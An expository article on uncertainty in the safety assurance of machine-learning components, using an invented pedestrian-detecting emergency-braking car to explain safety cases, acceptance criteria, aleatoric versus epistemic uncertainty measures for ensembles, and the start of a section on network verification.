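# Uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning components

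## What has to be shown about a learned component, and where uncertainty enters

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that gives people grounds to believe, before and throughout a system's service, that the risk it poses is acceptable. Engineers developed its methods for hardware that wears out and software that programmers write line by line. Cars, aircraft and robots now also contain machine-learning (ML) components, which learn their behaviour from data. To produce an object detector, for example, a training procedure adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs agree with labelled examples. The rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post is contained in those parameters, and no programmer wrote it. Someone must still argue that the detector is safe enough to use where it could hurt people.

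In an invented example, a car has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians, and it brakes by itself if a person is in its path and the driver does not react. The safety argument has to establish that the detector meets the manufacturer's requirement, which is to miss at most 1 pedestrian encounter in 10,000. An encounter is one occasion on which a pedestrian stands in or steps into the car's path, and a miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to confirm the person early enough for the car to stop. The requirement applies within the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Here, those conditions are town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in rain but not in snow.

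### From acceptable harm to an acceptable miss rate

A figure such as 1 in 10,000 is derived from an acceptance criterion, the level of risk considered acceptable for the whole vehicle, which is often a rate of harm per kilometre or hour. ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, allows several rationales for choosing this criterion. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) lists four: the system is at least as good as what it replaces, it prevents more harm than it causes, its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or it adds little to the lowest natural death rate in the population.

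Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the arithmetic that leads down from there. Hazardous behaviour does not always end in harm, so the rate at which a vehicle may show it can be higher than the accepted rate of harm:

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(S|C)\cdot P(C|E)\cdot P(E|HB)}$$

Here $A_H$ is the accepted rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ the accepted rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can hurt someone, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the outcome is severe. The detector can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, so dividing $R_{HB}$ by the frequency of encounters gives the accepted probability of a miss in each encounter.

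Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manufacturer accepts one severe injury from missed pedestrians per 200 million km, or $5\times10^{-9}$ per km. Every missed encounter has a pedestrian in the path, so the first probability is 1. Suppose also that the driver fails to avoid the collision in 1 missed encounter in 100, and that half of those collisions cause severe injury. The car may then miss a pedestrian once per million km. If an encounter occurs every 100 km, that is 1 miss in 10,000 encounters.

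The result depends on the accuracy of each factor. If drivers came to rely on the system and failed to react in 1 missed encounter in 10, the same vehicle-level criterion would allow only 1 miss in 100,000. Betschinske and colleagues report a similar objection from earlier work, that the conditional probabilities can depend on the system under assessment. They add that the decomposition does not include confidence levels for its terms. The standard's worked example for emergency braking concerns the opposite error, braking for no reason, and uses rear-end collisions caused by human drivers as the benchmark. A detector has to meet limits on both errors, because a car that often brakes for no reason could still miss few pedestrians.

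Published allocations work similarly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers an aircraft system that warns the crew of "No Entry" signs while taxiing. Loss of the warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, leaves $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight for signs that the detector misses. Assuming two signs per flight and a four-hour flight, the target halves to $2\times10^{-4}$. The requirement is stricter for automated driving. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses recorded traffic on German highways and concludes that a million hours between collisions would require a perception error rate below $10^{-5}$.

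### The safety case

The argument is usually presented in a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. An approving body must accept the safety case before deployment, and its owners must maintain it for as long as the system operates. Engineers often draw it as a tree in which broad claims split into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. A fragment for the braking example might contain the following.

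| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the operational design domain, the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian encounter in 10,000. |
| Context | The stated streets, speeds, light and weather; the definitions of "pedestrian", "encounter" and "miss"; a clean, correctly mounted camera. |
| Evidence | A test on 30,000 recorded encounters, in which the detector missed none. |
| Inference | The recorded encounters resemble those that customers' cars will meet, so the result carries over. |

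A sceptical reviewer can challenge any row. The definition of "pedestrian" may leave out a child on a scooter, or the people who labelled the recordings may have missed the same half-hidden figures as the detector did. The inference is the easiest row to overlook, because no test report states it. If all 30,000 encounters come from one dry summer in one city, the conclusion may be false even though the count is correct.

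### Why testing against a specification is not enough

The established way to assure ordinary software is to write down what it must do, review its design and code, and test it against the written requirements. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. They instead require a more rigorous development process where a failure would be more severe, on the view that rigour finds and removes development errors. But a pedestrian detector can miss a person even when all its code is correct and its training went to plan.

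The first difficulty in the routine is the specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misclassified images in a row the car can tolerate. Engineers can settle the distances and the counts, but what makes something a pedestrian is hard to specify, which is a large part of the reason for using machine learning at all. Burton (2023) calls this the specification paradox in the slides *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*. If a team learns from examples because nobody can specify the behaviour, it is unclear how the team would define the conditions under which the learned function is safe, or what a test on data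 from the same source would prove.

Learned components are also harder to test. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes a system testable, and a well-defined operating context. Emergency braking has no human fallback because it has to act faster than a person can. Determinism alone does not make a network easy to test. Pai points out that a trained network which no longer learns is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. But a car never meets exactly the same image twice, and a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about a similar one when small changes in the input can alter the output.

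The randomness in a network's failures therefore comes from the inputs it meets on the road, not from the network itself, as it would with a worn relay. Pai defines the failure probability of a learned model as the combined probability of all the inputs for which it gives a wrong output, so the figure depends on both the network and its surroundings. Burton describes how such a failure happens. Limits in the training data or the architecture leave the model with an insufficiency, which is exposed by a triggering condition such as heavy rain or a low sun. The model then produces a wrong output, the post-processing fails to compensate, and the vehicle acts unsafely.

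### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and unknown unknowns

Misses by the detector can look alike in a test log but need different remedies. In one miss, heavy rain blurs a figure at 40 metres into a grey column that could be a person or a bollard. Careful human labellers might disagree about the image, and a thousand more images of the same quality would not make it less ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data.

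In the second, a man in a wheelchair crosses in bright sunshine. The image is sharp and a person would recognise him without hesitation, but the training data contained no wheelchair users. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that suitable data or a better model could reduce it. Some methods are meant to split a network's total uncertainty into these two parts, but researchers dispute whether they can.

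The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only for a given choice of probabilistic model. Adding a thermal camera, for example, may remove much of the ambiguity in the rain, although more images from the first camera would not.

Gansch and Adee, who work at the car supplier Bosch, add a further category, ontological uncertainty, for things that the model of the world omits altogether. In their example, an observer of a universe with two planets reduces epistemic uncertainty by measuring the orbits ever more accurately, until the planets move in a way that only an unsuspected third planet explains. The braking example must contain unknown omissions too, but nobody can list them, because an omission stops being unknown once someone identifies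 it, as when an engineer notices that wheelchair users are missing from the data. Nobody can assign a probability to the omissions that remain, because a probability must refer to a specified event. Gansch and Adee conclude that developers of a system operating in an open environment can never disregard ontological uncertainty, and that the safety case should show how they addressed it.

### Where uncertainty enters

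Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, ask where these gaps in knowledge enter the development of a learned function and how they carry over into the safety argument. They start with the task and its environment. City traffic is too varied to describe completely, and no document fully captures what people intend the system to do, a problem engineers call the semantic gap. Someone also has to translate requirements such as "avoid collisions" into measurable properties, such as recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds) or robustness to sensor noise, and set a threshold for each. The description can also go out of date, because assumptions about who uses a street and how fast they move may no longer hold some years after the manufacturer writes them down.

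Data are another source of uncertainty because they act as an implicit specification for a learned function. Recordings may come from the wrong places or contain too few of the conditions that expose weaknesses. Labels contain errors, and Burton and Herd note that unconscious bias can concentrate those errors in particular classes of input. Synthetic images reduce the labelling problem, since the program that draws a pedestrian can also label its position, but they increase the risk that test conditions differ from real ones.

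The trained model is the third place where uncertainty enters. It may generalise poorly to unseen scenes or react unpredictably to small changes in its input. Its confidence scores may also not match how often it is correct. In a calibrated model, about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct, but ordinary training does not guarantee calibration.

All of this leads to doubt about the safety argument, which Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, meaning a lack of confidence that the safety case is complete and valid, and that it will stay valid. To find it, they use a scheme that Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011. The scheme marks each point where an argument relies on an assertion that its context is appropriate, its evidence trustworthy or its inference sound, and each of these assertions then needs its own justification.

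They try this on a pedestrian detector with a common safeguard, a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. This safeguard assumes that developers can say which images are too different, which they can hardly do without a firm definition of ordinary images. Experiments can measure how many strange images the monitor catches, but only for the kinds the experimenters thought of. Even if the monitor works, concluding that the detector misses fewer people also requires showing that strange images cause a substantial share of the misses. If most misses involve ordinary pedestrians in ordinary rain, even an excellent monitor supports that conclusion only weakly.

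### The acceptance condition and its proxy

In its ideal form the safety claim would say that for every input satisfying the assumptions, the output satisfies the guarantee. No realistic detector achieves this, so Burton and Herd, following Burton's earlier formulation, weaken it to a probability. Weight each possible input by how likely it is in the operational design domain. Among the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the share for which the guarantee holds must reach a set minimum:

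$$\frac{\sum_{i\in I,\;A(i)\wedge G(i,M(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i\in I,\;A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

$I$ is the set of all inputs, $M(i)$ is the model's output for input $i$, $A$ stands for the assumptions and $G$ for the guarantee. $P_{ODD}$ is the probability distribution of inputs in the operational design domain. In the braking example, each $i$ is an encounter, $A$ holds if the encounter falls within the stated streets, speeds and weather, and $G$ holds if the detector confirms the person in time. $AC$ is the component's share of the vehicle-level criterion, here 0.9999.

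Nobody can calculate the left-hand side, because nobody has $P_{ODD}$. Testers have a finite sample of inputs $j$, in which they count failures:

$$\lambda_M = \frac{\#\{j : A(j)\wedge \neg G(j,M(j))\}}{\#\{j : A(j)\}}$$

The testers then infer from $1-\lambda_M \geq AC$ that the real condition holds. Burton describes the measured failure rate as a proxy. The count gives every sampled input equal weight, however often it occurs on the road. Often the testers cannot observe the guarantee itself either, so they measure recall or robustness instead, on the hypothesis that these correlate with safe behaviour.

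The weighting of conditions alone can change whether the detector passes. Suppose it misses 1 encounter in 100,000 in clear conditions and 1 in 100 in fog at dusk. If fog at dusk makes up 0.1% of the test encounters, the measured miss rate is about 1 in 50,000 and the detector passes easily. In a river town where fog at dusk makes up 2% of encounters, the same detector misses about 1 in 4,800, more than twice what the requirement allows.

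Real detectors show differences of this kind. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a current object detector on a large public set of driving images and sorted its results on the validation images by weather and time of day. Over all conditions, the detector found 16,101 labelled persons and missed 8,549, a recall of 0.65. Recall was also 0.65 on clear days, and 0.58 on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 people and missed 17, which gives an estimated recall of 0.25 when the method's neutral starting assumption is included. These 22 people are too small a share of the total to have much effect on the overall recall. Herd and colleagues list the fog result among the situations that need more testing, but the data already support the stronger conclusion that recall is lower in these conditions, provided the 22 results are independent. A 95% confidence interval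 for the recall would then end at about 0.45, well below the overall value. However, several of those people may have appeared in the same image, in which case the evidence is weaker than 22 independent results would provide.

The recall of 0.65 is a rate per image, since each trial in that study is one person in one image. An approaching car takes a series of images, so it would not necessarily miss a third of the pedestrians it meets. Pai's sign detector, for example, has twelve images in which to confirm a sign. If each of twelve images gave an independent chance of detection, and one detection sufficed, the probability of missing a person in all of them would be $0.35^{12}$, about 3 in a million. But fog that hides someone in the first image is usually still there in the twelfth. Depending on how strongly the errors are correlated, the miss rate per encounter could be anywhere between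 3 in a million and 35 in 100, and we cannot determine it from the per-image recall alone. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) also reports experiments in which single-number estimates of common metrics tended to overstate how well a model performs.

Even the exact probability of a miss would not show whether the misses fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1 encounter in 20,000 and the detector misses every one of them, while it misses only 1 in 25,000 of everybody else. The total is 9 misses in 100,000 encounters, which is within the limit. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, ISO 21448 addresses this with a second condition, that no known scenario may expose specific road users to unreasonable risk. Because the condition covers only known scenarios, it protects wheelchair users only after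 somebody has discovered that the detector misses them.

### Dow's four levels, and where numbers run out

Burton and Herd call the difference between the measured failure rate and the real one the assurance gap. They describe how deep a doubt about it goes using a hierarchy of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is randomness in the world, which can be measured as a variance. Even if the detector's miss probability were exactly 1 in 10,000, the number of misses would vary from year to year. Level 2 concerns how strong a belief the given evidence supports, and it includes confidence intervals. If the 30,000 test encounters were random draws from the operational design domain, a test with no misses would support the claim of at most 1 miss in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

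Level 3 concerns the completeness of the evidence, which Dow calls its weight. The 30,000 encounters may not include enough fog, children or people carrying large objects for the calculation at level 2 to apply. A larger sample from the same streets would narrow the interval but wouldn't resolve this doubt. Subjective probabilities may still help here, though they express a judgement about evidence that nobody has collected. At level 4, even the structure is in doubt. Sorting encounters by weather, light and type of person assumes that the detector's failures depend on these features. They might instead depend on something the test records don't include, such as a certain pattern of paving.

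Uncertainty becomes impossible to quantify at the higher levels because, as Dow states, probability requires knowing the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. A confidence interval assumes both. Quantifying the doubt at level 3 would require a distribution over the missing evidence, and defending that distribution would require the structural knowledge that is in question at level 4. At that level, Burton and Herd see room only for qualitative judgement. They define a high-confidence safety argument as one whose assertions carry no more than mild uncertainty at each of the four levels, where "mild" means that the available information permits a precise judgement.

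This classification is persuasive as a diagnosis, and it explains why a larger test may fail to reassure a reviewer whose doubt is at level 3 or 4. But it is a weak way to measure uncertainty. The paper is theoretical, uses pedestrian detection only as an illustration, and gives no procedure by which two assessors would agree that a level 4 uncertainty is mild. Such a procedure is hard to imagine, given what level 4 means.

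Where nobody can define "pedestrian" well enough, Burton and Herd suggest making the requirement cover all obstacles or restricting the operating environment. Either change replaces a question about missing structure with one that tests can address, but the first causes unnecessary braking and the second limits where the car may use the function. Burton and Herd also treat the safety argument as provisional. Observations from operation can justify looser restrictions, but they can also reveal a new triggering condition, in which case the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until a new argument is ready.

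### Kinds of evidence

Burton holds that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough to show that the acceptance condition is met, so safety cases combine it with other kinds of evidence. Mathematical analysis can prove properties of a network over a limited region of inputs, or bound its error under stated assumptions. Statistical tests estimate how often the network fails, and controlled experiments test whether its uncertainty estimates rise when it is wrong. Trials of runtime monitors measure how many dangerous outputs the monitors stop and how many good ones they discard. Records from deployed systems contain situations that no test designer imagined. Experts judge what nobody has measured, including whether the safety argument is sound. Published safety cases offer precedents, and standards such as ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (on artificial intelligence in road vehicles) state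 what an assessor may expect.

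## Theory: whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be measured separately

An engineer cannot tell what to do next from a detector's output of "60% pedestrian" alone. If the doubt is aleatoric, as with the grey column in heavy rain, the manufacturer needs a better sensor or a car that slows down earlier. If the doubt is epistemic, as with the man in the wheelchair, the team can collect the missing data or narrow the operational design domain until it has them. Sale, Hofman and colleagues note in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that collecting more data is futile when only aleatoric uncertainty remains. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used introduction, names safety requirements among the reasons researchers took up the distinction.

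Reliably separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would also help the safety argument, because low epistemic uncertainty measured on the road would be evidence that the training data had covered the situation. Researchers disagree about whether the usual measurements support that inference.

### The entropy decomposition

A single network cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It gives one probability per class, and an output of 50% could mean that the image is ambiguous or that the network never learned about such images. Researchers usually obtain several predictions for the same image, for example from a deep ensemble (several networks trained separately on the same task), and treat disagreement among them as epistemic uncertainty.

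The standard measure of uncertainty in one prediction is Shannon entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a 50/50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. For $N$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_N$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the decomposition is

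$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term averages the entropy of all the members because we don't know which one is right. If we did, only that member's entropy would remain. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the choice of member and the label. It measures how much we would learn from the true label about which member is right.

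The following invented ensembles estimate the probability that an image shows a pedestrian.

| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half say 20%, half say 80% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Half say 0%, half say 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| All say 2% | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

In the first three rows the average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is the same, and how the formula divides it depends only on how much the members disagree. The last row could describe the man in the wheelchair, if every network had trained on the same data without wheelchair users and classified him as street furniture. The epistemic value is zero even though the error comes entirely from missing knowledge.

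### Objections to the entropy measures

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have and checks the entropy-based measures against them. It represents the learner's belief about the true class probability as a distribution over possible predictions. An ensemble is a small sample from that distribution.

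One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing, which statisticians often represent as a uniform belief over all probabilities from 0 to 1. For two classes, the formula then assigns only 28% of the total uncertainty to the epistemic part. It assigns 100% when the learner is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, even though that learner knows a good deal. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

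Another property is that the epistemic value should depend on how widely the belief is spread and not on where it is centred. Two members that predict 40% and 60% give an epistemic value of 0.020 nats, while two that predict 80% and 100% are equally far apart but give 0.075 nats, nearly four times as much.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that the epistemic value can fail to rise when the belief spreads out around the same mean, and Toure and Stephens (2026) repeat this in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. The claim appears to be mistaken. Such a spread leaves the average prediction, and therefore the total uncertainty, unchanged. Because entropy is concave, the spread lowers the average entropy of the individual predictions, so the epistemic value, which is the difference between the two, must grow. The supporting example compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5. The total does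 fail the corresponding requirement, because it should also rise but stays the same.

Treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also causes a problem before training, when a learner should have maximal total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are on the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves an aleatoric value of zero, even for images that are truly ambiguous. The learner also estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the data it has seen so far, so the estimate is poor when it has seen little. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the set. The aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data increased, although the photographs had not become any less ambiguous.

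The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also varied with the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a deep ensemble, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose. With a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters of one trained network, almost all of the increase was epistemic. An engineer could therefore draw different conclusions about the same images depending on the method used.

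### The variance-based alternative

Sale and colleagues replace entropy with variance and treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the true class is $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta_k$ be the uncertain probability of that class. The law of total variance then gives

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_k(1-\theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

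and the values for all classes add up to a figure for the whole prediction. Where all members say 50%, the aleatoric part for each class is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. Where half are certain of each answer, the values are reversed.

| Desired behaviour | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic value is highest under complete ignorance | No | No |
| Wider belief around the same mean raises the epistemic value | Yes | Yes |
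| Wider belief around the same mean raises the total | No, unchanged | No, unchanged |
| Moving the belief towards 50/50, with the same spread, raises the aleatoric value | Not always | Yes |
| Moving the belief, with the same spread, leaves the epistemic value unchanged | No | Yes |

Using variance therefore removes the dependence on location, since members at 40% and 60% have the same epistemic variance, 0.01, as members at 80% and 100%. It does not fix the treatment of ignorance, because only one third of the total variance is epistemic under a uniform belief, while all of it still is under the two-way conflict. The two versions performed almost alike when Sale and colleagues tested how well the epistemic value of a five-network ensemble separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On each of four pairs of datasets, the two scores differed by at most 0.013 on a scale where 0.5 is chance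 and 1 is perfect.

The repair has a drawback for rare hazards. The variance of a probability with mean $\mu$ cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so Toure and Stephens point out that it shrinks towards zero for any class with a low mean probability. Suppose one network in ten gives a 10% chance of a pedestrian and the other nine give none. The variance is 0.0009, the same as if half the networks gave 47% and half gave 53%. Toure and Stephens divide the variance by $2\mu$, which makes the result in the first case fifty times that in the second.

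They tested this on software that uses photographs of the retina to decide which patients to refer to a doctor. Ranking cases by the new score for the serious grades of disease reduced a combined measure of missed serious cases by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. However, the new score loses the location independence that variance had restored. How the network produced its multiple predictions affected the results at least as much as the choice of formula.

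### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

The objections so far concern the formula applied to the learner's whole belief. In practice, it is often applied to only five or ten members. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restricts the readings further, because some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values cannot occur, whatever the members predict.

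With two classes and five members, the aleatoric value is zero only if every member is certain. The members can then split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic value must be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. A positive epistemic value below 0.500 nats is possible only if at least one member is less than certain, and that member's entropy adds to the aleatoric value.

For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove how far the aleatoric part can shrink while the total stays fixed. If two members are both uncertain, moving their predictions apart by equal amounts keeps the average the same but lowers the members' mean entropy, so the aleatoric part shrinks and the epistemic part grows. This can continue until at most one member is uncertain. At low total uncertainty, the limiting case is four members certain that there is no pedestrian and a fifth that gives a pedestrian probability of $s$. The aleatoric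 value is then $H(s)/5$ and the total is $H(s/5)$, where $H(s)$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $s$ and $1-s$.

| Fifth member's probability $s$ | Average prediction | Aleatoric | Epistemic (highest possible for this average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.112 | 0.086 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.139 | 0.186 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 0.500 |

The aleatoric value on this limiting curve never exceeds $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.139 for five members, and the forbidden region lies below that value. The table implies that when five members give one class an average probability above about 93%, the epistemic value must be smaller than the aleatoric one. With ten members, the threshold is about 98%. In a very large ensemble, 5% of members could be certain of a pedestrian and the rest certain of none, which would make all the uncertainty epistemic, but five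 members cannot represent that state.

For more than two classes, the claim that the limit always has at most one uncertain member is a conjecture without a general proof. Simulations support it, as do the trained networks that Christensen and colleagues examined.

They connect the limit with epistemic collapse, the observation that epistemic readings shrink as networks get larger, even where the training data remain inadequate. They trained networks with 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving out three classes of each set to serve as unfamiliar images. Larger networks were more accurate and better at flagging the unfamiliar images, but the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. The aleatoric value was often the better of the two at flagging unfamiliar classes, which is supposed to be the job of the epistemic value. (Other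 benchmarks also find the two estimates strongly correlated.)

The geometry is only part of the explanation. It limits how high epistemic readings can be for confident predictions, which larger networks make more often, but it does not determine how far below that limit the readings fall. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge other causes, including Andreas Kirsch's 2025 proposal that a large network already averages over many smaller ones inside itself, so separate copies disagree less. The share also rises with the number of ensemble members, partly because a small sample underestimates disagreement. When Christensen and colleagues corrected for this bias, the average epistemic value stayed mostly flat as they added members.

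### Disagreement and missing knowledge

Adding members relaxes the limit but does not guarantee that disagreement reflects what the networks failed to learn. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two kinds of input. One hidden coin toss sets the label of every input of the second kind. The training data contain only inputs of the first kind and carry no information about the toss. The uncertainty about the second kind is entirely epistemic, because anyone who knew the result of the toss would know the labels. It stays at 0.693 nats however much training data of the first kind is added, but a single labelled example of the second kind removes it.

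In a noisier version of this problem, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on it, and the measured disagreement between networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. The networks had all learned almost the same hedged prediction, so their disagreement was near zero even though the epistemic uncertainty was not.

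That result assumes training across many simulated versions of a problem, which is not how manufacturers usually train a detector. Young analyses models fitted once to a fixed dataset, using a linear model with more parameters than examples. In this setting, the ensemble's variance on an unfamiliar input depends on the random values from which training started, and doubling the scale of those values quadruples the variance. The exact rule may not hold for deep networks, which are far more complicated. But both results are reasons to doubt, without separate evidence, that an ensemble's disagreement measures missing knowledge.

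### Whether the distinction is well defined

Some researchers object that even a perfect measuring method would have no fixed quantity to measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which normally counts as aleatoric, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The distinction is therefore unambiguous only within a chosen model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) likewise calls the entropy split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the features. *JUCAL* (2026) states more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as in the earlier example of the thermal camera.

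*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible in practice, given a chosen model, from uncertainty that is irreducible under the underlying theory. Nearly all of a pedestrian detector's aleatoric uncertainty is of the first kind. For example, the detector may be unable to tell whether a figure in the rain is a person or a bollard, but a closer look would show which it is.

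Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* and call the common usage incoherent. They find "aleatoric" applied to four quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. The values of these quantities can differ, so a proof or an experiment about one may provide little information about another.

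One reply is that an engineer only needs a distinction that helps with the next decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues grant that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clearly useful for choosing new data. Mutual information is a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run, and total entropy was a better one in the settings they studied. Yet teams that used mutual information to pick the next examples to label obtained better models than those that used total entropy. This is probably because mutual information tracks what the model would learn from the next few examples, which is what matters when labelling is done in small batches.

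Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, defend the distinction more strongly. They call it essential because aleatoric uncertainty indicates a hard problem, while epistemic uncertainty indicates a prediction that shouldn't be trusted. Their tests on language models only partly support this. On factual recall questions, where missing knowledge should matter most, their epistemic estimate predicted wrong answers barely better than chance.

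The two positions are compatible once we specify what is held fixed. For a given camera, network and data-collection plan, the amount of uncertainty the plan would remove is well defined. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend framing the question this way, starting from the decision at stake and the consequences of getting it wrong. Young similarly divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. If wheelchair users account for 1 encounter in 20,000, another 10,000 ordinary encounters will include an average of 0.5 encounters with wheelchair users. A recording session with wheelchair users addresses the gap directly, but a reader cannot tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty whether more of the same data or data from elsewhere is needed.

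### What a low epistemic reading supports

A safety case may infer from a low epistemic reading that the ensemble members gave similar predictions for that input. It may also use the reading as a warning signal if trials in the operational design domain have shown that the detector misses fewer people when the reading is low. The trials support this use only within the conditions they covered. Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably show whether the model is trustworthy.

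A low epistemic reading from an ensemble does not show that the training data covered the situation, because networks with the same gap in their training can agree on the same wrong answer. It also does not show that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, so it cannot justify a decision to stop collecting data. When a small ensemble makes a confident prediction, the calculation always makes epistemic uncertainty lower than aleatoric, so observing that it is lower provides no information.

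A high reading is somewhat more useful, because disagreement between ensemble members shows that training did not settle the answer, and the car can slow down while engineers look for the cause. But any threshold between high and low is valid for only one configuration. If the manufacturer moves from five members to ten, or replaces the network with a larger one, the same road scene can produce a different epistemic value, and the team has to repeat the trials that justified the threshold.

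## Mathematical guarantees: network verification, generalisation bounds and conformal prediction

Formal verification, generalisation bounds and conformal prediction each provide a theorem-backed guarantee about when or how often a model is wrong, which agreement between the members of an ensemble does not. The proofs are rarely disputed, so a reviewer of the braking system has more reason to ask whether the theorem's conclusion concerns pedestrians at all, and whether its assumptions hold in customers' cars.

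### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to prove that

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

This proof covers every input in $X$, whereas a test checks only a finite number of them. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time without an answer.

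Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An invented network with two ReLU neurons illustrates the method. Its input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, its neurons compute $h_1=\max(0,\,x-0.5)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,0.5-x)$, and its output is $y=h_1+h_2$. The requirement is $y\leq 0.6$.

The verifier first propagates ranges of values through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the sum is at most 1, which is too loose a bound for the proof. The verifier then splits the input range at 0.5. Below that point $h_1$ is zero, and above it $h_2$ is zero, so the sum is at most 0.5 in either half, which completes the proof.

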